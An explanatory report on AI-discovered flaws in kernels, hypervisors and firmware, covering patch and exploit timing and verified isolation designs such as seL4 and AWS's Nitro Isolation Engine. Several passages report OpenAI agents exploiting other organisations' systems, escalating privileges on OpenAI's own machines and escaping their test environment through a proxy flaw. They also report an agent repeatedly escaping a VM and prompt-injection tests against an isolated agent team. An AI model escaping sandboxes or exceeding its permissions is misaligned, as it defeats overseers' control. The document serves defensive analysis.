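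A severity score is also a poor guide to the danger to a particular user. Red Hat assessed the five Linux flaws that Nicholas Carlini had found with Claude. It rated two Low and two Moderate, and judged the fifth not to be a security issue. One of those rated Low was the 23-year-old overflow in the NFS server, which Carlini considered remotely exploitable. Red Hat expected it to cause a crash at worst, and noted that the server is not normally exposed outside an internal network. These ratings apply to Red Hat's own products in their usual configuration, and the company has a commercial reason to reassure customers. Scores for the TCP flaw from October also differed. The US national vulnerability database scored it 9.8 out of 10, while Red Hat scored it 5.9 because an attacker has to win a race condition, according to InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект зламав ядро Linux менш ніж за годину без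 участі людини* (2026).

Among records where the flaw's age is known, severe flaws at least ten years old appeared 6 to 11 times as often per month in July to October 2026 as in 2025. Most of this increase follows the rise in records overall. The share of old flaws among records with a known age grew by 6 to 9 percentage points, so there was a shift towards older code, but it was much smaller than the increase in monthly counts.

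The finding on age is much better evidence about the Linux kernel than about software in general. Lbath and colleagues know the age of the flaw for most kernel records but only 2% to 3% of others. The range of 6 to 11 is also based on Windows, open-source packages and other software with dated releases, so it is not an estimate for the kernel alone.

The kernel's total may have grown less steeply than the total for all software. Greg Kroah-Hartman's figure of about 100 kernel records a week in 2025 comes to roughly 430 a month. Horne's figure of more than a thousand patched in October 2026 is at least 2.3 times that. For all software, the October count was 4.3 times the monthly average for January to October 2025. The gap may be smaller, since "more than a thousand" is only a minimum.

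### Time to fix

Despite the extra reports, the typical time from report to fix has hardly changed. The Zero Day Initiative gives vendors 120 days to fix a flaw and publishes the dates of the report and the release. In a sample of 1,417 of its advisories, the median time for fixed cases was between 96 and 119 days every year from 2016 to 2026. In the most recent quarter it was 148 days, the highest yet, but that figure covers only 28 cases over six weeks.

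Chrome has become slightly faster at handling reports from outsiders. The median time was 50 days from 2020 to 2023, 44 in 2025 and between 36 and 45 in 2026. Reports that credited an AI system took 16 to 26 days. These reports may have been clearer, included a proposed fix or described simpler flaws.

A steady median is good news for vendors, who had more to fix, but it counts only fixed flaws and so could hide a backlog. If a vendor fixed half of its reported flaws in 100 days each and never fixed the rest, its median would still be 100 days. None of the sampled advisories credits an AI system, so the sample shows only how vendors handle ordinary reports during the surge. Maintainers have fixed only a small share of the AI findings that laboratories sent them in bulk.

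These medians are not specific to kernels. The Linux project publishes most of its CVE records only after merging a fix, so the records alone cannot show how long its developers took to fix the vulnerabilities.

### Time to attack

CISA adds a flaw to its catalogue when it has reliable evidence of an attack. Among flaws added within 90 days of getting a CVE record, the median time from record to listing has been between 2 and 5 days each year since 2022. Between 24% and 30% of each year's entries were listed on or before the day of the record. Public exploit code appeared a median of 5 days after the record in 2026, compared with 1 to 2 days in 2020 to 2025.

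Google's security company Mandiant reports a much bigger change, according to Lbath and colleagues. The first observed attack came an average of 63 days after the fix in 2018 and 2019, 5 days after it in 2023, and an estimated 7 days before it in 2025. Mandiant measures from the fix instead of the CVE record, and it uses a mean, which a few attacks that began long before the fix can lower sharply. Most of the fall also came before AI systems were finding vulnerabilities in real software.

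Lbath and colleagues offer two explanations for the lack of change in CISA's data. Defenders may have kept pace with the extra findings, or attackers may not yet have used AI widely or in ways that catalogues capture. The records cannot show which is right.

CISA's figures for 2026 cover only records published up to mid-July, because an attack may take months to come to light. The data also measure how soon attackers use a new flaw, not how many attacks they carry out. An attacker could use AI to break into a thousand companies through flaws already in the catalogue without changing the median or the number of entries.

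### The rise in AI-assisted attacks

On 24 November 2026 the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September (Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers had combined publicly available automated hacking tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. One of these tools, Artex, was reportedly used in an October attack on the European Commission, and the FBI has warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups use it.

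This rise began after the period covered by Lbath and colleagues' attack data, so the two findings don't conflict. The NCSC's assessment also changed during the autumn. In late September, Martin reported that software makers were issuing fixes at record rates but that nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. In early November, officials still saw no rise in exploitation to match the number of vulnerabilities being found.

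More recent data might not have shown the rise either. In its post *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, the NCSC observed that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel", and its examples include forgotten keys and unprotected interfaces. Such attacks need no new vulnerability, so they add no entries to a catalogue of newly exploited ones.

Martin's account includes no count from the NCSC, so the size of the rise is unclear. The agency describes the attacks as noisy and easy to detect, so it may notice a larger share of them than of quieter attacks by people. It believes good security practice would have prevented nearly all of the AI attacks.

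The NCSC expects attackers' abilities to keep growing. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, it told organisations on 1 December to expose less to the internet and install fixes within hours, after two models solved the UK AI Security Institute's hardest hacking test, which had no planted flaw.

### Whether attackers have used new low-level flaws

No public report appears to describe an attacker who used AI to find a new flaw in a kernel, hypervisor, firmware or compiler and then exploited that flaw in an attack, though two cases come close.

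Copy Fail, a Linux flaw that Theori found with help from its AI scanner, became public on 29 April 2026. There were reports of attacks by the next day, according to a UCLA notice (2026). On 1 May, CISA listed the flaw as exploited. OffSeq's *Exploitation of ‘Copy Fail’ Linux Vulnerability Begins* reports that Microsoft saw only limited exploitation, mostly people testing the published exploit. Attackers therefore used a kernel flaw that AI had helped to find, but they learned of it from the defenders who published it.

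In the other case, AI agents acted without human direction. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating found and exploited previously unknown vulnerabilities in other organisations' systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face, according to Lbath and colleagues. The agents also used a Linux kernel flaw, CVE-2026-53362, to gain higher privileges on OpenAI's own systems, as Kovacs reported in *OpenAI Agents Exploited Linux Kernel Flaw on Company's Own Systems* (2026). CISA added the flaw to its catalogue. It is unclear whether the agents discovered the flaw or it was already known.

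CISA listed three more exploited Linux flaws in September, according to The Hacker News' *CISA Flags Three Linux Kernel Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (2026). There is no public evidence that AI played a part in those attacks.

The absence of a confirmed case is only mildly reassuring. Attackers rarely reveal how they found a flaw, and older research cited by Lbath and colleagues found that attacks on undisclosed vulnerabilities lasted an average of 312 days before disclosure. If an attacker had begun using such a flaw in September 2026, the public might not learn of it until the following summer.

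### How soon open-weight models catch up

Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners, hoping that defenders could fix important software before attackers had a comparable model. How much this helps depends on how long it takes before anyone can download such a model. Lbath and colleagues bring together several estimates of that delay.

| Basis of the estimate | Delay behind closed models |
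|---|---|
| Release of GLM 5.3 after partners received Mythos Preview | 4 months |
| US government assessment of GLM 5.3 | About 4 months |
| Estimates by the UK AI Security Institute and Epoch AI | 4 to 7 months |
| Scores on twelve security benchmarks | About 8 months, with a range of 5.4 to 10 |
| First documented use on real software, with most findings correct | About 10 months |
| First documented use on real software, with expert precision | About 14 months |

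The last two delays are longer because they depend on someone using a model successfully and publishing the result. The model may have been good enough months earlier, so Lbath and colleagues treat these delays as upper bounds.

The four-month figure is the most worrying, but it is based on a narrow comparison. In a test by Anthropic, GLM 5.3 developed complete browser exploits in 12% of 410 attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos Preview. The difference could easily be due to chance. A browser test doesn't show that the two models are equally good at finding kernel flaws, although open-weight models have already done well on router and modem firmware.

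Restricting access therefore gives defenders a head start of some months, in which they need to find flaws, fix them and install the fixes. The Zero Day Initiative's median time to a fix is about 100 days, and companies can then take six months or more to update 90% of their machines. The total is more than nine months, which is longer than most estimates of the head start. Defenders can still benefit if they begin with the most exposed software and install those fixes faster than usual.

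Restrictions on access can also hurt defenders. A volunteer who maintains a kernel driver may be unable to use the best model, while a criminal may be able to buy access from an illegal reseller. Both can use open-weight models, but nobody can later withdraw those models from the criminal.

### Rediscovery and the 90-day embargo

The estimate that others rediscover 5.7% of privately held flaws in a year dates from 2017, when people did most of the searching. If others rediscover a share r of flaws each year at a steady rate, the chance that someone rediscovers a particular flaw within d days is 1 − (1 − r)^(d/365).

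With r at 5.7%, the risk during a 90-day embargo is about 1.4%. If AI has raised r to 50%, the risk would be about 16%. The 50% is an assumption, since nobody has published a current estimate.

| Share found again in a year | Risk in 7 days | Risk in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 5.7% (the 2017 estimate) | 0.1% | 1.4% |
| 50% (assumed) | 1.3% | 16% |

A maintainer might accept a 16% risk that someone else will find a single flaw, especially as that finder may also be a defender, but the same rate would be a serious problem for a laboratory that holds hundreds of flaws. If OpenAI had kept all 948 of its Linux flaws secret for 90 days, it could have expected others to find about 14 of them at the old rate and about 149 at the assumed one. Fadilpašić noted that about a third of the flaws were already under public discussion ten days after the scan. OpenAI's own reports may have prompted some of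 that discussion.

The risk may also be concentrated in the first few weeks after a new model's release. The formula spreads rediscoveries evenly over the year, but many users get a new model at once and may point it at the same code on the same day. Willy Tarreau's account of duplicate kernel reports fits this pattern.

At the assumed rate of rediscovery, the seven days that Linux developers will normally hold back a finished fix carry about the same risk as a 90-day embargo did at the old rate. Shorter embargoes are reasonable if rediscovery has become that common. But they help users only if distributions are ready to ship the fix when it becomes public, and some distributions were not ready in the case of Copy Fail.

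## Hardening the systems that AI runs on

AI models depend on the same kinds of firmware, kernels, hypervisors and compilers as other cloud software. The owners of this code can use agents to find and fix flaws before attackers exploit them. How well this works depends on who can read it, who can fix it and how quickly fixes reach the servers.

### The layers under an AI service

At the bottom of the software stack, a root of trust and management firmware start the server and check what it loads. Accelerators, such as GPUs, do most of an AI model's calculations. Each has its own firmware, and the operating system controls it through a driver. Above these are the host's kernel and a hypervisor or container system that keeps customers' workloads separate. A model compiler turns the model into instructions for the accelerator.

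AWS's *The components of the Nitro System* describes Nitro, Amazon's name for the cards, security chip and hypervisor that control each server in its cloud.

| Layer | Who can read the code | Who can fix it | How a fix reaches machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root of trust and management firmware | AWS for Nitro; anyone for the open-source Caliptra | The firmware's owner | AWS updates running servers; nobody can change code built into a chip |
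| Accelerator firmware and drivers | Often only the chip's maker | The chip's maker | The provider updates the firmware; whoever runs the guest usually updates the driver |
| Host kernel | Anyone, for Linux | Linux maintainers, then each distribution | The operator installs it, usually with a restart |
| Hypervisor | AWS for Nitro; anyone for KVM and Xen | The hypervisor's developers | AWS replaces it on running servers; others may have to move or stop guests |
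| Model compiler | Anyone, for Google's XLA | The compiler's maintainers | Users install a new version and recompile their models |

AWS can replace the whole hypervisor while customers' virtual machines keep running, and can update the most important firmware on its cards in the same way. This removes a common reason for delaying fixes, the need to interrupt customers' work. But AWS gives no figure for how soon a fix reaches every server.

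MacDonald and colleagues point out that flaws in a chip's built-in code or circuit design cannot be fixed in chips already made. For this reason, AWS has applied formal methods to the start-up code of its main card.

AWS designs some of its accelerators and buys others. Its hypervisor assigns them to customers' virtual machines, which normally run the drivers themselves. A provider can therefore have fully updated hosts while some customers still use outdated drivers.

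More organizations handle a Linux fix, because each distribution has to adapt it to the versions it supports. Red Hat does this for its customers and uses AI tools to sort incoming reports. Some flaws in the main code don't reach every distribution. For example, one of the five Linux flaws that Nicholas Carlini found with Claude requires a feature that Red Hat's products don't support.

AWS uses the proof language Lean in its work on Neuron, the software that compiles models for Amazon's AI chips, according to Computer Weekly's *AWS bets big on Lean programming language to bring mathematical guarantees*.

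### What a flaw could expose

AWS reserves processor cores and memory for each virtual machine so that customers on the same server don't share a core's caches, which can leak information. The hypervisor enforces this division, so an attacker who controlled the hypervisor could ignore it.

An AI company also has to protect its models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. AWS called their security "paramount" in a statement quoted by AWSInsider (2024). Encryption protects weights on a disk or a network, but the accelerator needs them in readable form to run the model. An attacker who controls a layer beneath the model may be able to copy them at that point, and repairing the server afterward won't recover the stolen copy.

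Kernels and hypervisors also limit what AI agents can do. In an August 2026 test by Trail of Bits, an agent told to escape a virtual machine did so repeatedly, according to SC Media's *AI agent repeatedly escapes virtual machine in security test*.

The weak point may also be a program outside these layers. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (Alhindi, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents left their test environment in July 2026 through a flaw in the proxy that supplied them with software packages. The proxy was their only permitted connection to the outside. A kernel and hypervisor without flaws would not have closed this route.

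### The evidence for each kind of hardening

Lbath and colleagues graded the evidence for 15 proposed defences. They call it strong if a defence improved security in real use, someone other than its vendor measured this, and a second organisation or several years of data confirmed it. Evidence is moderate if it includes any measured result on real software that does not come from a vendor alone, and weak otherwise. These are the grades most relevant to low-level software:

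| Defence | Grade | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Memory-safe languages | Strong | Memory errors fell from 76% of Android platform vulnerabilities in 2019 to below 20% in 2025 |
| Smaller attack surface | Moderate | Tailoring kernels to their use removed 50% to 85% of the code or functions open to attack |
| Scanning one's own code | Moderate | Three vendors shipped many times more fixes than before |
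| Automatic updates | Moderate | Silent updates patched half of the vulnerable machines in 27 days, compared with 41 days for manual updates |
| Formal verification with language models | Weak | Proofs that 239 entry points in 123 libraries don't crash on inputs of limited size |

Lbath and colleagues found no study that tested any of these defences against an attacker using AI. A defence that removes flaws should work against any attacker, but one that only makes an attack tedious may be less effective against an agent that can try thousands of times.

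The Android result mostly reflects new code. Rewriting old code is much harder. So far, language models have translated C programs of at most a few thousand lines, a tiny fraction of the size of Linux, into the memory-safe form of Rust.

Memory-safe languages still allow other kinds of flaws. Caliptra's firmware is written in Rust, yet 15 of the 34 known core-firmware security bugs in MacDonald and colleagues' set involve missing permission checks, faulty authentication or signature checks, or races between checking a value and using it. An agent that understands what the code should allow is more useful against these bugs than a stricter language.

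Removing code works against every kind of flaw. The Nitro Hypervisor has no network software, general-purpose file system or drivers for peripheral devices, so it can't have flaws in those components. A server that only runs AI models needs few of an ordinary kernel's features, so its kernel is a good candidate for similar cuts. Language models can help with this work. Lbath and colleagues cite a vendor that used one to remove a fifth of the code that a stranger could reach before logging in to OpenSSH, a remote login program. That figure doesn't measure how many attacks the removal prevented.

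Scanning has a similar gap in its evidence, because a count of fixes does not reveal how many flaws remain.

The grade for formal verification is weak for proofs written with language models because the main result comes from one vendor's report. People have been proving isolation software correct for much longer, and their proofs have a better record.

### seL4

seL4 is a microkernel, a kernel that does as little as possible and leaves drivers, file systems and other services to separate programs with fewer privileges. It has about 10,000 lines of code, and its developers completed the proof that the code matches its specification in 2009. In more than 15 years of testing and use, nobody has found a case where the verified code departs from the specification, according to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs*. The foundation promotes seL4, but the code and proofs have been public since 2014,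 so outsiders could have contradicted it.

According to *seL4* (Heiser, 2026), the seL4 kernel runs in drones, national security systems and NIO electric cars. Its use in data centres is less advanced. The company Neutrality is building Atoll, a cloud hosting platform based on seL4 that is meant to come with a proof that customers are isolated from one another.

The proof applies only when seL4 runs on a single processor core, but modern servers have dozens or hundreds. Researchers are working on a version for several cores. The proof also doesn't rule out one program learning another's secrets by measuring how long operations take.

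Size is another obstacle to verification. Heiser explains that the effort grows roughly with the square of the specification's length, so a specification ten times as long would take about a hundred times the work. Engineers therefore have good reason to verify only a small part that enforces isolation.

### AWS's Nitro Isolation Engine

AWS took this approach with the Nitro Isolation Engine, a small Rust component that handles all access to the memory, processor state and devices of virtual machines. The rest of the hypervisor still controls which machines are created and when they run, but it can no longer access their data directly and must send requests to the engine. The engine checks each request, so a flaw elsewhere in the hypervisor should not expose a customer's data. Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation*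 calls the result the first formally verified hypervisor in a commercial cloud. Android's pKVM also puts a small component in charge of isolation.

The main privacy proof uses a property called noninterference. If two states of the system look the same to an observer but differ in another customer's private data, the two resulting states must still look the same to the observer after any step. Otherwise, the observer could learn something about the private data. A further theorem establishes that no virtual machine can alter another's private state.

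The models and proofs had about 260,000 lines when Mulligan (2025) announced the project in *Nitro Isolation Engine*, and have since grown to about 330,000. They cover the operations that start, run and shut down virtual machines. Chong, Dockins and colleagues list PCI device management and the virtual interrupt controller among the parts still to be verified. The PCI gap matters particularly for AI because accelerators usually connect to a server as PCI devices. The engine also debuted on general-purpose servers with Amazon's Graviton5 processor, not on servers built around accelerators.

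Saidi acknowledges in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* that the proofs assume the Rust compiler and the hardware are correct. For some configurations of seL4, a separate proof covers the compiled program, so users don't need to trust the compiler. AWS plans to let third parties inspect the engine's code and proofs, so specialists could judge whether the theorems guarantee what customers expect.

### AI's part in these proofs

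People wrote the original seL4 proofs mostly by hand. Amazon Science's account of the Nitro proofs describes a proof assistant and custom automation but does not mention AI. The AWS code library that supports the Nitro proofs now includes tools that let AI agents work in the same proof assistant, according to Paulson's *AI and Isabelle*. It is unclear whether the Nitro team used these tools for its own proofs.

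Researchers have tested models on theorems that people had already proved about seL4. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, trained a small model on steps from seL4's proofs, excluding the theorems used for testing. The model proved 51.67% of 660 theorems. In an earlier study, GPT-4 had proved 27.06% of a different selection of 340. A later system combined trained models with conventional proof tools and proved up to 77.6% of another set of seL4 theorems, according to *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification*.

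The models could do less of a new verification project than these figures suggest. People had already chosen the theorems, written the definitions and divided the argument into manageable steps. Zhang and colleagues also gave their model the definitions and earlier results relevant to each theorem. Their model may be more useful for maintenance, since developers have to repair many proofs whenever the kernel changes. The small model can run on a company's own computers, which helps if the code is confidential.

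Even a correct proof can be hard to maintain. When Paulson had Claude convert a 214-line geometry proof from another proof system, the result was nearly 1,500 lines, which he cut to 900. He argues that people must inspect such proofs and make them readable, because an AI system might exploit a mistake in the proof checker.

### Isolating agents with a verified kernel

Alhindi built a prototype that uses seL4 to restrict a team of AI agents. Each agent and each tool runs in its own isolated compartment and can communicate only through connections fixed before the system starts. In a simulated accounts office, the agent that reads email has no connection to the bank. One agent can approve a payment and another can send it, but neither can do both.

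Alhindi tested the design against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text an agent will read. On a standard benchmark, the restrictions reduced successful attacks from 48% to 7% without significantly reducing the agents' ability to do their work. When the attacker controlled the agent's own code, the kernel still blocked 73% of attacks. The rest presumably used permissions the agent needed for its job.

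The kernel can't check whether a permitted action is sensible, so the approval agent can still accept a false invoice, and agents can still pass a hidden instruction to others in the team. The prototype ran on an emulated processor. The language model ran elsewhere, so the design does nothing to protect the model's weights. The design is best suited to teams with a fixed job, because nobody can add a connection after the system has started.

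### The unverified edges

seL4's developers have found small defects in every kind of unverified code in the kernel, including start-up code and code that depends on assumptions about the hardware or compiler. They have also found defects in configurations that the proofs don't cover, such as those for several cores. This fits Lbath and colleagues' observation that verified systems have failed mostly where they meet unverified code.

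Agents could be useful here. A proof covers the central part of the seL4 kernel, so it makes sense for people or agents to concentrate on the few thousand lines around it. Version 17.0.0 of seL4, released in the second half of 2026, fixed problems in unverified configurations and in code outside the proofs. In *seL4 News*, the seL4 Foundation thanks Anthropic for reporting a number of these problems, some of which affected security. It is unclear whether a model found them.

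### What companies report about their own systems

AWS has published more about proofs and design than about flaws found by scanning. It reports a proof that the code that reads control messages on its main Nitro card is free of memory errors, whatever arrives over the network. AWS also says it had the security company NCC Group examine claims about the Nitro system, such as that no employee can put code directly onto a host. These assurances about how the system works are useful, but they don't indicate how many flaws remain in the unverified parts.

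Google has discussed bugs that agents helped to find in its XLA compiler, and Microsoft has discussed bugs they helped to find in Windows. Three root-of-trust projects also run agents on proposed changes. None of these examples concerns accelerator firmware. This gap matters because accelerators hold model weights in readable form, and usually only their makers can examine the firmware code.

Companies that run powerful agents need to install kernel fixes quickly even on machines that no outsider can reach. The OpenAI agents that used a Linux kernel flaw in July 2026 were already inside the company's systems.

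### Could a few shared components be cleaned once for everyone?

Much of the world's computing depends on a small set of shared components, such as Linux, KVM and a few compilers. A single organisation could pay to search them for vulnerabilities, and everyone who relies on them would benefit from the fixes. OpenAI's October scan of Linux cost $1.2 million, which is cheap by the standards of the AI industry.

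Someone has to review and merge fixes for the vulnerabilities a scan finds, so removing them from a shared component requires money for its maintainers as well as for the scan. Lbath and colleagues suggest that scanning helps most when whoever runs the scan can also make the fixes, since outside maintainers have left most bulk reports unfixed.

Such a project cannot fix closed firmware, which only its manufacturer can repair. Some manufacturers have little reason to spend money on products they no longer sell.

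Late deployment also limits the benefit. A provider that can update running servers may remove a flaw from its whole fleet while other companies are still planning a restart. Until a fix is deployed, sharing a component can make matters worse, because one flaw exposes everyone who uses it, as Copy Fail did with Linux. Running several independent versions of a component would reduce this risk, but AI may not be able to produce them cheaply. In a benchmark that Lbath and colleagues cite, three versions written by language models provided only 43% of the benefit of truly independent ones, presumably because the models made some of the same mistakes.

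Even if a single cleanup removed every flaw, new code would introduce more. Suppose developers add n flaws each month and remove a share q of the existing ones. The total levels off at n/q flaws, where additions equal removals. With 200 new flaws a month and 10% removed, that is 2,000. After a complete cleanup, the total would reach about 1,400 within a year.

These numbers are invented, and q would probably fall as the easier flaws disappeared. But the formula shows why it is worth continuing to check each change. If review before release caught half of the new flaws, the long-run total would also halve, to 1,000. Google's Sashiko caught roughly half of the missed bugs in its test on Linux.

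The hopeful argument is therefore strongest for small shared components whose owners can pay for continuous checking and install fixes quickly. An open root of trust or a cloud provider's isolation engine could meet these conditions. Linux is too large and changes too fast for anyone to remove all its flaws in a single effort, but regular scanning could still leave it with far fewer than it has now.
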